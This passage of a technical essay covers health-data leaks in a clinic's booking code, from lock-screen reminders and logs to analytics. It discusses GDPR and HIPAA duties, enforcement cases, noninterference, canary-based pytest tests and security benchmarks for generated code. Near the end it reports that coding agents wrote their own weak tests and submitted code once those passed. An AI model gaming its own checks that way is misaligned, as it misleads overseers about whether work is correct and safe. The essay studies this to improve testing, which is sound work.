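The original reminder, "Oncology appointment tomorrow at 09:30", gives a patient everything she needs at a glance. The clinic could make it more reserved in stages:

| Text on the lock screen | What a bystander still learns | What the patient loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Appointment tomorrow at 09:30" | The day and time | Which department to go to |
| "You have an appointment tomorrow. Open the app for details." | The day | The time, unless she unlocks the phone and opens the app |
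| "You have a new message" | That the clinic has written to her | Any sign that the message is urgent |

The first version has few drawbacks, because most patients know why they booked and the app can show the department once the phone is unlocked. It may confuse someone with appointments in two departments on the same day. With the second version, a patient without a connection can't check when she has to be there. The third version hardly works as a reminder, because it looks the same as a notice about opening hours and she may not open it until the appointment is over. The clinic could use its attendance records to compare how many appointments patients miss with each version.

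For a general clinic, the first version seems the best default because it leaves out the department, which is the most sensitive part of the original text and the one patients need least. If the clinic also encrypts the reminder or has the app fetch it, Apple and Google don't receive the appointment time either. With fetching, though, some patients on slow connections will at first see only "You have a new message". Patients who share a phone could switch to the third version in the settings, and those who want the department could switch back to the original.

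The phone adds the app's name and icon to all of these notifications. If the app is called "Riverside Cancer Care", a bystander can tell what Maria is being treated for even when the notification only says "You have a new message". To prevent this, the clinic would have to rename the app.

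## What GDPR and HIPAA require of these channels

The law that applies to the clinic determines whether it must take "Oncology" out of its reminders or merely should. A clinic in Dublin falls under the EU's GDPR, and one in Chicago probably falls under HIPAA, for which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed rules. Both laws set general standards for organisations rather than listing what a program may log or show on a lock screen, so somebody has to work out what the standards mean for a particular line of code.

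People often confuse three separate questions: whether a log line is unlawful, whether the clinic has to report it, and who is responsible for it. A log line can break the law without being reportable, and a clinic may have to report a breach even if its security was adequate.

### The booking function under GDPR

Under GDPR, the clinic is a controller because it decides why and how to use personal data. A company that handles the data on the clinic's behalf, such as a log-monitoring service, is a processor. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so it includes a patient number when the clinic holds the list that links the number to a patient.

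The function's log call passes the whole patient object:

```python
log.info("Booking %s for %s", slot.start, patient)
```

GDPR's data minimisation principle, Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* explains that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose otherwise. The clinic wants to trace bookings, and a booking number would do that, so the log line breaches Article 5(1)(c). This is true even if nobody ever opens the log, because GDPR counts recording and storing data as processing. The clinic can't justify the line by saying that the diagnosis might be useful one day, because it has to specify its purposes when it collects the data.

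The database's error text raises a question of security:

```python
return {"ok": False, "error": str(exc)}
```

Article 5(1)(f) requires appropriate security for personal data, including protection against unauthorised processing. Under Article 32, the controller decides what is appropriate by weighing the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the data and the risk to the people concerned. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a hack of the Bulgarian tax agency, that a disclosure to outsiders does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But the controller has to prove that it was adequate. The clinic would struggle to do so, because a generic message with a reference number costs almost nothing and programmers have known about the danger of raw error text for decades.

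The analytics call sends an email address to an outside company:

```python
analytics.track("appointment_booked", {"email": patient.email})
```

Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless one of its exceptions applies. The Court of Justice reads "health data" broadly, so the article may cover the event even though it contains no diagnosis. In its 2024 *Lindenapotheke* judgment, the Court held that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. An email address tied to a booking at a clinic looks at least as revealing. One exception in Article 9 covers the provision of health care by people under a duty of professional secrecy. The clinic can rely on it to store the booking, but hardly to share the booking with an analytics company. For that it would probably need Maria Keller's explicit consent,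 and a general "I accept" on a cookie banner is unlikely to be explicit enough.

The reminder is different, because the patient does need a message:

```python
text=f"{slot.department} appointment tomorrow at {slot.start:%H:%M}"
```

Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design and by default. "By design" means that the controller applies principles such as data minimisation both when designing a system and while running it. "By default" means that, unless the patient changes a setting, the system uses only the data each purpose needs and limits who can see it. An appointment reminder works without naming the department, so a setting that shows "Oncology" should be off until the patient turns it on, and offering an opt-out is not enough.

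The maximum fine under GDPR depends on which article is breached. Breaches of the principles in Article 5 or of Article 9 carry a maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for Articles 25, 32 and 33 is half those amounts.

### The same function under HIPAA

HIPAA covers only some of the organisations that handle health information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security and Privacy* (2021) lists health plans, health care clearinghouses (which convert billing data between formats) and health care providers who send health information electronically in certain standard transactions, typically to bill an insurer. HIPAA may not cover a clinic that takes only cash and files no electronic claims, and it does not cover a company that sells a symptom diary directly to the public. Some of the rules also apply to "business associates", the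 contractors that handle protected health information (PHI) for a covered organisation.

HIPAA's counterpart to minimisation is the minimum necessary standard in section 164.502(b). A covered organisation must make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI it uses, discloses or requests to what the purpose needs. Under section 164.514(d), reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the clinic must identify which staff need PHI for their work and which categories they need, then make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. System administrators don't need diagnoses, so the log line fails this test much as it fails GDPR's. According to Ohio State University, an organisation also may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. The clinic's `Patient` object is much smaller than a medical record, but a developer who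 logs the whole object has skipped the same step of asking which parts the purpose needs.

The standard has exceptions that GDPR's minimisation principle lacks. The university's list includes disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, disclosures to the patient, and disclosures that the patient has authorised or the law requires. If the clinic sends Maria's record to a surgeon who is about to operate on her, it doesn't have to trim the record first. The treatment exception depends on the recipient and the purpose, so it doesn't cover every program in a hospital, or even the log line that a program writes while sending the surgeon's copy.

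In November 2026 HHS published a revision of HIPAA's privacy rule. The department dropped a proposed further exception to the minimum necessary standard, for disclosures that help coordinate an individual patient's care, after public comments persuaded it that the exception would erode patients' confidence in the privacy of their health information (National Law Review, *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). The revised rule expressly allows such disclosures to social services agencies and similar bodies, but the minimum necessary standard still applies when the coordination counts as health care operations (National Law Review, *HIPAA Privacy Final Rule Changes*). Code that refers a patient to a home-help service therefore can't simply attach the whole patient object. Organisations have until 19 July 2027 to comply.

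### The reminder, the bystander and the contractor

Sending Maria the message "Oncology appointment tomorrow at 09:30" does not break HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, because disclosures to the patient are exempt. But a relative who glances at her phone may see it too. HIPAA permits incidental disclosures, which happen as a by-product of a permitted one, such as when a visitor overhears a nurse. HHS's *Incidental Uses and Disclosures* excludes disclosures that result from a failure to apply reasonable safeguards, or the minimum necessary standard where it applies.

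HHS has not settled what counts as a reasonable safeguard for a lock screen, but its advice on answering machines covers a similar situation. A doctor's office may leave a message to confirm an appointment, and HHS suggests that it leave only its name and number and whatever else is needed for the confirmation. By that standard, a notification can show the day and time of an appointment, but naming the department is hard to defend. A clinic can more easily defend showing more detail if the patient chose it, for much the same reason as under GDPR.

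The reminder also passes through Google's or Apple's servers, and the analytics event goes to another company. Before a contractor may handle PHI for the clinic, it must sign a business associate agreement with the clinic under sections 164.502(e) and 164.504(e). The agreement commits the contractor to use the data only as allowed, protect it, report breaches and bind its own subcontractors to the same terms. An analytics company may not lawfully receive patients' email addresses without such an agreement or the patients' authorisation, however few fields the event contains. Even with an agreement, the event would violate the minimum necessary standard, because counting bookings doesn't require email addresses. The same rules apply to an outside company that monitors the clinic's logs.

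Push services are harder to classify. HHS exempts mere conduits, such as the postal service and internet providers, which carry information but rarely look at it. A conduit may store data temporarily during delivery. Google's push service can read a notification and keeps it for a while if the phone is off, but it arguably still qualifies as a conduit. A notification company that stores a searchable history of every message it has sent does not. Since the clinic may not know whether a service qualifies, it has a legal reason as well as a practical one to send an almost empty push notification.

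### The logging that HIPAA requires

HIPAA requires organisations to log activity in systems that contain electronic PHI, so developers can't prevent leaks by logging nothing. The audit controls standard, in section 164.312(b) of HIPAA's Security Rule, requires mechanisms that record and examine this activity. A separate provision requires organisations to review the records regularly, including audit logs and access reports. A clinic, for example, has to be able to find out if an employee browses the files of patients she isn't treating.

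The standard concerns activity, so the clinic can satisfy it without copying anything clinical:

```python
audit.info("user=%s action=book patient=%s", user.id, patient.number)
```

This line records who did what to which patient's record. The patient number still points to Maria, so the audit log is PHI and the clinic has to restrict and protect it. But if the audit log were stolen, it would do far less harm than the original log file.

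The Security Rule, which dates from 2003, gives organisations considerable discretion. It labels some measures "required" and others "addressable". An organisation that finds an addressable measure unreasonable in its circumstances must document why and adopt an equivalent if that is reasonable. Encryption of stored PHI is addressable, so an American clinic may keep unencrypted log files with a written justification.

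HHS proposed a stricter version in January 2025 that would remove most of this discretion and require encryption with few exceptions, but it has not become law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". HHS had received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The separate privacy rule of November 2026 leaves the Security Rule unchanged, according to The National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy*, although some people have described it as a "security" measure.

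### When the clinic has to report a leak

Suppose a developer at the clinic finds Maria's diagnosis in the logs. She discovers that the same log call has recorded data on several hundred patients, and she fixes it the same day. The clinic has been breaking the law since that call first ran. Separate provisions determine whether it must now tell anyone.

GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Under Article 33, the controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the breach is likely to put them at high risk, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too. The controller must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it does not report.

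If the doctor runs the server herself and nobody else can open the log, no unauthorised person had access. The log line still contained more data than it needed, but there is no breach to report. Most clinics would have a harder case. If five administrators and an outside monitoring company could search the log, the clinic has until Thursday morning to establish who read what. With several hundred diagnoses in the log, it would struggle to argue that a risk to the patients is unlikely.

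HIPAA presumes that any use or disclosure of PHI not permitted by the privacy rule is a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a low probability that the information has been compromised. The organisation must consider at least four factors: what the data were and how easily they identify someone, who received them, whether that person actually viewed them, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk. Section 164.414(b) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2018) places the burden of proof on the organisation. Without records of who accessed the log, the clinic has little evidence to meet that burden.

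HIPAA's definition of a breach also excludes some accidents. An employee who unintentionally comes across PHI, in good faith and within the scope of her job, has not caused a breach if nobody goes on to misuse it. The developer's search on Monday probably qualifies. The exclusion doesn't apply if the monitoring company received the log without an agreement. The clinic would then have up to 60 days from discovery to notify the patients. It would have to notify HHS within the same period if the breach affected 500 or more people, and otherwise by early the following year.

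The EU's proposed reforms would change GDPR's reporting duty more than any other part of the law. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 in its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Controllers would notify the regulator only of a breach "likely to result in a high risk", and would have 96 hours to do so, as LexBlog (2025) explains. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces that the member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. That position keeps the higher threshold and the 96 hours, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that negotiations will begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its position. The current 72-hour rule applies until Parliament and the member states adopt a text.

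The change would matter to a clinic that finds diagnoses in a log only its own administrators could read. That is plausibly a risk, but perhaps not a high one, so the regulator might never hear of it, even though the log line would be just as unlawful as before.

Another part of the package concerns pseudonymous data, such as the log line "Booking 09:30 for P-20417". The member states would keep the definition of personal data and add an Article 25a to clarify when pseudonymised data fall under it. The privacy group noyb is more pessimistic about the text and expects user IDs, tracking IDs and IP addresses to regularly fall outside GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. If so, most log files would legally contain much less personal data than they do now.

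For the clinic's own logs this seems unlikely. The idea behind the new article, as Lewis Silkin describes it, is that the same data may be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. The Court of Justice has already accepted this idea. The clinic has the patient list, so P-20417 remains personal data for the clinic. It also remains personal data for the clinic's processors, which would include a monitoring company working on the clinic's behalf. noyb's concern is more convincing for advertising and analytics companies that collect identifiers for their own purposes, because those companies would largely judge for themselves whether they can identify anyone.

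### What regulators have punished

Meta's case is the closest to the clinic's log line. In 2019 the company announced that it had found user passwords stored in readable form on its internal systems. Krebs on Security reported that some 2,000 engineers or developers had made about nine million queries for data that included such passwords. The Irish Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry that April and fined Meta €91 million in September 2024.

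The commission found four infringements: Meta had failed to secure the passwords (Articles 5(1)(f) and 32(1)) and, after discovering the problem, had failed to notify the regulator of a breach (Article 33(1)) and to document breaches (Article 33(5)). No outside party had received the passwords, so a company can have a notifiable breach even when only its own staff can search the place where sensitive values are stored.

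| Case | What leaked | Amount | Provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Ireland, 2024) | Passwords, to internal systems | €91 million fine | GDPR Articles 5(1)(f), 32(1), 33(1) and 33(5) |
| Central YMCA (UK, 2024) | Email addresses of people in an HIV programme, to the other recipients | £7,500 fine | Security provisions of the UK GDPR |
| GoodRx (US, 2023) | Medicines and health conditions, to advertising companies | $1.5 million penalty | Health Breach Notification Rule; FTC Act |
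| BetterHelp (US, 2023) | Email addresses and the fact of seeking therapy, to advertising companies | $7.8 million for customers | FTC Act |
| Healthline (California, 2025) | Titles of articles that suggested a diagnosis, to advertising companies | $1.55 million settlement | California Consumer Privacy Act |

None of the American cases in the table rests on HIPAA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, used its own powers to pursue GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts, and BetterHelp, which offers online therapy. It accused them of promising to keep health data private and then passing it to companies such as Facebook. GoodRx's penalty was the first under the Health Breach Notification Rule, which applies to certain health apps and services that HIPAA does not cover. The FTC applied the rule to a company that had sent out the data itself, through tracking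 code on its site and in its app, although the rule had seemed to be about hackers. A developer therefore can't assume that the analytics event is safe because the product falls outside HIPAA.

BetterHelp had scrambled some email addresses with a hash function before uploading them. This gave little protection, because Facebook could hash its own users' addresses the same way and look for matches. Hashing Maria's address before sending it to the analytics company would protect her just as little.

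HHS tried to apply HIPAA to the same kind of tracking and partly failed. In guidance issued in December 2022 and revised in March 2024, it said that a visitor's IP address could be PHI when combined with a visit to a hospital's public page about an illness. The American Hospital Association sued, and in June 2024 a federal court in Texas vacated this part of the guidance because such a visit doesn't show whose health it concerns, since the visitor may be a student writing an essay. HHS dropped its appeal two months later.

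The ruling concerns only anonymous visits to public pages, although some accounts suggest it is broader. The clinic's analytics event identifies a patient by her email address and reports that she has booked an appointment, so it is still a disclosure of PHI. The clinic needs either the patient's authorisation or an agreement with the company to cover the disclosure.

The European fines in the table are for security failures. The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) describes Meta's mistake at least as well, since a log doesn't need passwords, but it is not among the infringements. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a regulator usually learns of a leaking log after an incident, when the weak security is already obvious and there is little need to argue about what the log was for. A clinic that logs too much but never has an incident may never face a regulator. The duty to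 minimise data still applies, but the threat of fines alone can't be relied on to keep diagnoses out of log files.

### Who answers for code that a model wrote

Neither GDPR nor HIPAA makes an exception for AI-generated code. A clinic that decides to run an AI-generated booking function on its patients' data is the controller under GDPR and the covered entity under HIPAA, so it is responsible for what the function discloses. The company that supplies the code model doesn't become a processor or business associate just because its model generated the function. It would become one if the clinic gave it patient data to handle, for example by pasting a real error message into a prompt.

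Under GDPR, a regulator can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement, as the Court of Justice held in its 2023 *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment. It is enough that the controller could not have been unaware that its conduct infringed the law, even if its management did not know about it. If the clinic put the model's code into production without reading it, not knowing what the code did looks more like negligence than a defence. The clinic might have a better argument if it had reviewed the code carefully and missed a leak buried in a database driver's error text.

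An outside firm that runs the clinic's booking system shares the responsibility. It is a processor under GDPR and a business associate under HIPAA, and both laws impose security duties on it directly. A firm that writes the software, hands it over and never touches patient data is neither. GDPR's preamble only encourages software makers to consider data protection when designing products. The clinic would have to recover its losses through its contract with that firm, and the firm through its contract with the model's supplier, if the supplier's terms allow it.

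The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and the destruction of data, but its preamble states that an infringement of privacy does not by itself create liability. Maria could instead claim compensation from the clinic under Article 82 of GDPR. In the Bulgarian case the Court of Justice accepted that fear of misuse can count as damage, though she would have to show that her fear is well founded. An American patient can complain to HHS but can't sue under HIPAA, and would have to rely on state law.

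HIPAA requires the clinic to sanction employees who break its security policies. Those sanctions could apply to a developer who accepted the model's code, but not to the model. The legal duty therefore stays with people and organisations, whether or not a model should act on it unasked. To meet that duty, the clinic has to notice the disclosure before the code goes live.

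## Why functional tests do not detect the leak

The clinic will probably look for leaks with the tests it already has. The leaking booking function passes those tests and would pass any number of others like them.

A functional test compares only values that the developer asked for. A leak through a secondary channel leaves those values unchanged and either puts the sensitive value somewhere else or adds detail to a part of the result that the test doesn't compare. Every such test therefore gives the same verdict for a leaking version and a clean version of the same program.

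Adding more test inputs doesn't help detect the leak. If two versions of a program produce the same compared values for every input, a test that reads only those values can't tell the versions apart, even in a suite with one test for every possible patient and slot. Higher coverage (running a larger share of the code) doesn't help either, since the two tests below already run every line of both versions of `book`.

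### Two versions and one test file

Suppose the original function is in `booking_leaky.py`. The file `booking_clean.py` has the same imports and the same `Patient` class, but this function:

```python
def book(patient, slot, db, push, analytics):
    try:
        booking_id = db.add_booking(patient, slot)
    except Exception as exc:
        log.error("Booking failed: %s", type(exc).__name__)
        return {"ok": False, "error": "We could not book this appointment."}
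    log.info("Booking %s stored", booking_id)
    push.schedule(patient.device, at=slot.start - timedelta(days=1),
                  text=f"Appointment tomorrow at {slot.start:%H:%M}")
    analytics.track("appointment_booked", {})
    return {"ok": True, "booking_id": booking_id}
```

The following file tests both versions with pytest, a common Python testing tool. `Mock()` creates a stand-in object that accepts any call and records it, so the tests need no real database or push service.

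```python
from datetime import datetime
from types import SimpleNamespace
from unittest.mock import Mock
import pytest
import booking_clean, booking_leaky

both = pytest.mark.parametrize("clinic", [booking_leaky, booking_clean])
MARIA = dict(number="P-20417", name="Maria Keller", device="a81f",
             email="maria.keller@example.org", diagnosis="breast cancer")
SLOT = SimpleNamespace(start=datetime(2026, 11, 3, 9, 30), department="Oncology")

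@both
def test_books_and_reminds(clinic):
    db, push = Mock(), Mock()
    db.add_booking.return_value = 58
    patient = clinic.Patient(**MARIA)
    result = clinic.book(patient, SLOT, db, push, Mock())
    assert result == {"ok": True, "booking_id": 58}
    db.add_booking.assert_called_once_with(patient, SLOT)
    reminder = push.schedule.call_args.kwargs
    assert reminder["at"] == datetime(2026, 11, 2, 9, 30)
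    assert "09:30" in reminder["text"]

@both
def test_reports_a_failed_booking(clinic):
    db = Mock()
    db.add_booking.side_effect = RuntimeError("slot taken")
    result = clinic.book(clinic.Patient(**MARIA), SLOT, db, Mock(), Mock())
    assert result["ok"] is False and result["error"]
```

All four runs pass, two for each version. In the leaking version, the stand-in for the analytics company records Maria Keller's email address, but no assertion checks it. The log line with her diagnosis doesn't appear during the test because Python by default discards log messages below the level "warning", though the clinic's server keeps them.

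The failed booking is just as misleading, because the stand-in database raises an error, "slot taken", that the tester made up. The real database's error may include the whole rejected row, but the test never returns that error, so a tester who read the output carefully would still find nothing wrong.

A stricter functional test can make matters worse. A developer who compares the whole reminder with an expected text takes that text from the request or from the program's current output. A test based on the leaking version would require "Oncology appointment tomorrow at 09:30", and the clean version would fail it.

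In *DUALGAUGE*, a benchmark for generated code, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) call functional tests "structurally blind" to a class of security failures. Their example is a function that reads a file. Given a hostile file name that points outside the permitted folder, the safe and unsafe versions both return nothing and exit normally, but the unsafe version has tried to open the file first. Their argument mostly concerns hostile inputs, because the flaws they study typically do no harm until an attacker sends one. The clinic's leak, however, happens on every ordinary booking, including the one in the test.

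### Noninterference compares two runs

A reader of the clinic's log learns something about Maria's diagnosis if a different diagnosis would have produced a different log. Computer scientists use the term noninterference for the case where the log would be the same whatever the diagnosis. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the concept for computers shared by people with different security clearances. Under its definition, deleting every command from high-clearance users must not change anything that low-clearance users observe.

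For a program like the booking function, a closely related definition is handier. Divide the inputs into a public part p, which the observer may know, and a secret part s. Write seen(p, s) for everything the observer can see when the program runs on them. The program has noninterference if

```
for all p, s and s′:    seen(p, s) = seen(p, s′)
```

Any two runs with the same public inputs must look the same to the observer. The clinic has to apply this definition separately to each observer. For a system administrator, seen(p, s) is the content of the log, and for the analytics company, it is the events the company receives.

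The definition refers to two runs and cannot be reworded to refer to only one. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why. It describes a run as a trace, the sequence of states that a system passes through, and a system as the set of its traces. Some security rules are trace properties, which each trace obeys or breaks on its own. One of the paper's examples is "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file." A tester can see a violation of this rule in a single run.

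Noninterference is different because whether a trace is acceptable depends on the system's other traces. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about whole sets of traces a hyperproperty. A trace property is the set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is the set of permitted systems, each represented as a set of traces. In an earlier version of the paper, Clarkson and Schneider (2008) describe a breach of noninterference as a pair of traces with the same public inputs and different public outputs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the specification languages and checking methods that researchers have since developed for hyperproperties.

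A small example shows what a single run leaves open. Suppose a treatment starts at hour t, which the log's readers may know, and lasts s hours, which is secret because a long infusion suggests chemotherapy. The program logs the hour at which a nurse should next check on the patient. The table gives the logged hour under three possible rules, always with t = 9:

| Rule for the next check | s = 1 | s = 3 | s = 5 |
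|---|---|---|---|
| t + 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| t + s | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| t + 1 if s is at most 3, otherwise t + 2 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

A tester who runs each program once with s = 1 gets 10 every time and can't tell which programs leak. A second run with s = 3 proves that the rule t + s leaks, because the output changes to 12 although t is still 9. Anyone who reads that log can subtract 9 and learn how long the treatment lasts. The same two runs don't expose the rule in the bottom row, which discloses only whether a treatment lasts more than three hours. The tester needs a run with s = 5 to notice that leak. Two runs with the same output therefore don't rule out a leak for values of s that the tester didn't try.

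The words "breast cancer" in a log line from a single run are not enough to show that a program leaks patient data. A program that logs "Breast cancer unit opens at 09:00" every morning writes the same two words and discloses nothing about any patient. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer has to compare the line with what the program would have logged for someone else, which requires a second run, real or imagined.

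Clarkson and Schneider also show that a specification can satisfy noninterference even when a program that implements it does not. For example, a specification might let a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule for choosing among them. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit meets this specification but discloses the secret. Trace properties don't have this problem, because if all the permitted runs satisfy one, any subset of them does too. A developer's request to a code model is similarly loose. It doesn't specify what the log lines contain, so a function that logs the whole patient record still meets the request.

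### Some outputs have to depend on secrets

Strict noninterference would forbid programs that everybody accepts. Suppose a login page compares the typed password, which is public, with the stored one, which is secret, and logs "login failed" if they differ. Two runs with the same typed password can then produce different logs, depending on the stored password. The clinic's booking page has the same problem, because the message "This slot is taken" discloses that another patient has an appointment then.

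Noninterference forbids both a log line that reports a failed PIN attempt and one that contains the PIN, although they can reveal very different amounts of information. If all 10,000 possible values of a four-digit PIN are equally likely, the log's reader starts with log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of uncertainty. A line reporting that a known guess failed rules out one value and removes about 0.00014 bits, while a line containing the PIN removes all 13.3.

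The usual repair is declassification, a deliberate and permitted release of information derived from a secret. Somebody writes down a function d(p, s) that gives exactly what the observer may learn, and the definition becomes

```
for all p, s and s′ with d(p, s) = d(p, s′):    seen(p, s) = seen(p, s′)
```

For the login page, d is whether the typed and stored passwords match. The "login failed" line is now allowed, because when d is the same in both runs, the line appears in both or in neither. A line containing the stored password is still forbidden. If someone types 1111 and the stored password is 2222 in one run and 3333 in the other, d is "no match" both times, but the log lines differ.

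The same formula covers the reminder on Maria's lock screen. If d contains only the day and time, the formula allows "Appointment tomorrow at 09:30" but not "Oncology appointment tomorrow at 09:30". If a patient has chosen to see the department, d includes that too. The clinic has to choose d, and setting it to the entire patient record would have permitted every leak in the booking function. The choice depends on what information the purpose requires, a question that also arises under GDPR and HIPAA.

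### Searching the output for a canary value

Nothing prevents a developer from testing the log too. She can put a canary value, a unique fake secret, into the patient record and search every output for it. This addition to the test file does that for the diagnosis:

```python
import logging
from uuid import uuid4

def observe(clinic, diagnosis, caplog, capsys):
    caplog.clear()
    caplog.set_level(logging.DEBUG)
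    db, push, analytics = Mock(), Mock(), Mock()
    db.add_booking.return_value = 58
    patient = clinic.Patient(**{**MARIA, "diagnosis": diagnosis})
    result = clinic.book(patient, SLOT, db, push, analytics)
    return [caplog.text, *capsys.readouterr(), str(result),
            str(push.mock_calls), str(analytics.mock_calls)]

@both
def test_diagnosis_stays_inside(clinic, caplog, capsys):
    canary = uuid4().hex
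    seen = observe(clinic, canary, caplog, capsys)
    assert not any(canary in text for text in seen)
```

`caplog` and `capsys` are pytest's tools for capturing log lines and printed text. The leaking version now fails and the clean version passes. The call to `set_level` is essential because Python would otherwise discard the "info" line during the test, and the leaking version would pass again.

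The test needs only one run because a random 32-character string almost never appears by accident. If the string appears in the log, the log's contents depend on the diagnosis. The test catches any code that writes the whole patient object to the captured outputs during this run, including a forgotten `print` or a log call in another file. If the clinic runs the test after every change, it also catches the leak that appears when a developer later adds `@dataclass`.

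The test cannot detect leaks in code that it doesn't run. Here the database accepts the booking, so the test never reaches the error path. The developer could add a second test in which the stand-in database raises an error containing the canary, but she would have to know that real databases include rejected rows in their error messages. Running the test against a real PostgreSQL server and provoking a real error is safer but takes more work.

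A search for the exact string also misses a diagnosis that the code has encoded, hashed, shortened or escaped for use in a web address. The code may also log only a consequence of the diagnosis, such as "priority: high" for every cancer patient. A test patient whose diagnosis is a random canary string never triggers that line, because the string isn't on any list of cancers. Some fields cannot hold a canary. HIV status, for example, has only two or three possible values, and each also appears in plenty of harmless text.

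Comparing two runs, as the definition of noninterference suggests, finds many of these altered values:

```python
@both
def test_diagnosis_changes_nothing(clinic, caplog, capsys):
    assert (observe(clinic, "breast cancer", caplog, capsys)
            == observe(clinic, "asthma", caplog, capsys))
```

This test fails if the log contains an encoded or hashed diagnosis, or a priority that differs between the two patients. It is easier to disrupt than the canary search because timestamps and random booking numbers also make runs differ, so the tester has to hold them fixed. It still depends on a good choice of values, since two cancer diagnoses with the same priority would produce the same line.

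Both tests miss the word "Oncology" in the reminder because it comes from `slot.department`, which stays the same when the tester changes the diagnosis. They also miss the email address in the analytics event because they treat only the diagnosis as secret. Giving every field its own canary would reveal more, but some fields belong in some outputs. The push service needs the device token, for example. The tester therefore has to write down where each field may go, which again means specifying the function d.

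Leaks to outside companies are harder to test for. `Mock()` records what the booking function passes to the analytics service, but analytics scripts and crash reporters also collect data without any call that a mock could record. To find these leaks, the clinic would have to run the complete application with canary patients and inspect the network traffic, the web server's log and the error emails.

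The objection is right that tests can detect leaks, but somebody had to recognize the unstated requirement that the diagnosis must not reach these outputs before writing the canary test. A developer who never thought about the log would write neither the safe log line nor the test. The same applies to coding agents that write their own tests. Patir and colleagues found that agents without access to the benchmark's tests wrote their own and submitted their code once those passed, even though those tests did not match the benchmark's requirements. Training that rewards a model for passing functional tests also gives both versions of `book` the same reward.

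### Benchmarks with hidden security tests

Researchers who measure the security of generated code write the missing security tests themselves and keep them hidden from the model. Three recent benchmarks pair these tests with functional tests of the same program and count a solution as successful only if it passes both.

Testing functionality and security on the same tasks prevents a misleading result. Earlier studies often measured them on separate tasks, so a model could improve its security score by avoiding risky operations altogether. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of CodeLlama-7B that other researchers had trained to write secure code. On separate benchmarks, this version had become much more secure without losing functionality. On *CWEVAL*'s tasks, which test both, 7.4 per cent of its solutions both worked and were secure, compared with 13.8 per cent for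 the original model.

Their benchmark contains 119 tasks, each with a secure reference solution and at least one insecure one. The insecure solution passes every functional test but fails at least one security test, so functional tests alone can't distinguish it from the secure one. In one task, the program must accept only web addresses within a given domain, here `example.com`. The insecure solution checks only whether the site's name ends in `example.com`. It passes the functional test, which uses an address at `music.example.com`, but fails the security test because it also accepts `attack-example.com`.

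*BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write complete web backends, the parts of applications that run on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. Security experts wrote the attacks. For a calculator, the functional test sends a sum and checks the answer, while an attack sends program code instead and checks whether the server executes it. After the tests, Vero and colleagues also search the files and the database for passwords and unencrypted secrets. Of all the checks in the three benchmarks' papers, this is the closest to a canary search.

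DualGauge has 307 tasks with about six functional and six security tests each. Every security test specifies an attack and a result that the attack must not achieve. A language model then uses the code, its output and a trace of the executed lines to determine whether the program passed.

| Benchmark | Weakness types | Disclosure in error messages | Disclosure in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualGauge | 90 | Included (CWE-209), as is debugging output (CWE-215) | CWE-532 not included |
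| CWEval | 31, which the paper does not name | Not stated | Not stated |
| BaxBench | 13 | CWE-209 not included | CWE-532 not included |

DualGauge and BaxBench both include CWE-117, which covers forged log lines, and BaxBench has an application called "Logger" to test it. A model could score perfectly on CWE-117 and still log every diagnosis. Other parts of these benchmarks might catch some log leaks, since DualGauge includes the broad CWE-200 and BaxBench's inspection could find a password in a log file that the program leaves behind. CWEval's security tests check return values, running time, memory access and side effects, and its paper never mentions logs. None of the three papers describes a test that looks for a patient's data in the log after an ordinary request.

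DualGauge's results for error messages also need some caution. Its judging model agreed well with human reviewers, making 36 errors on 307 cases, but the paper breaks down the security cases for only ten weakness types, none of which is a disclosure type. Under its instructions, the judge should also pass code that has explicit validation, sanitisation or authorisation checks, and fail code that lacks a control even when the attack doesn't succeed. A judge that followed these instructions literally might fail the clean booking function, which has no such check and protects the diagnosis by leaving it out of the log.

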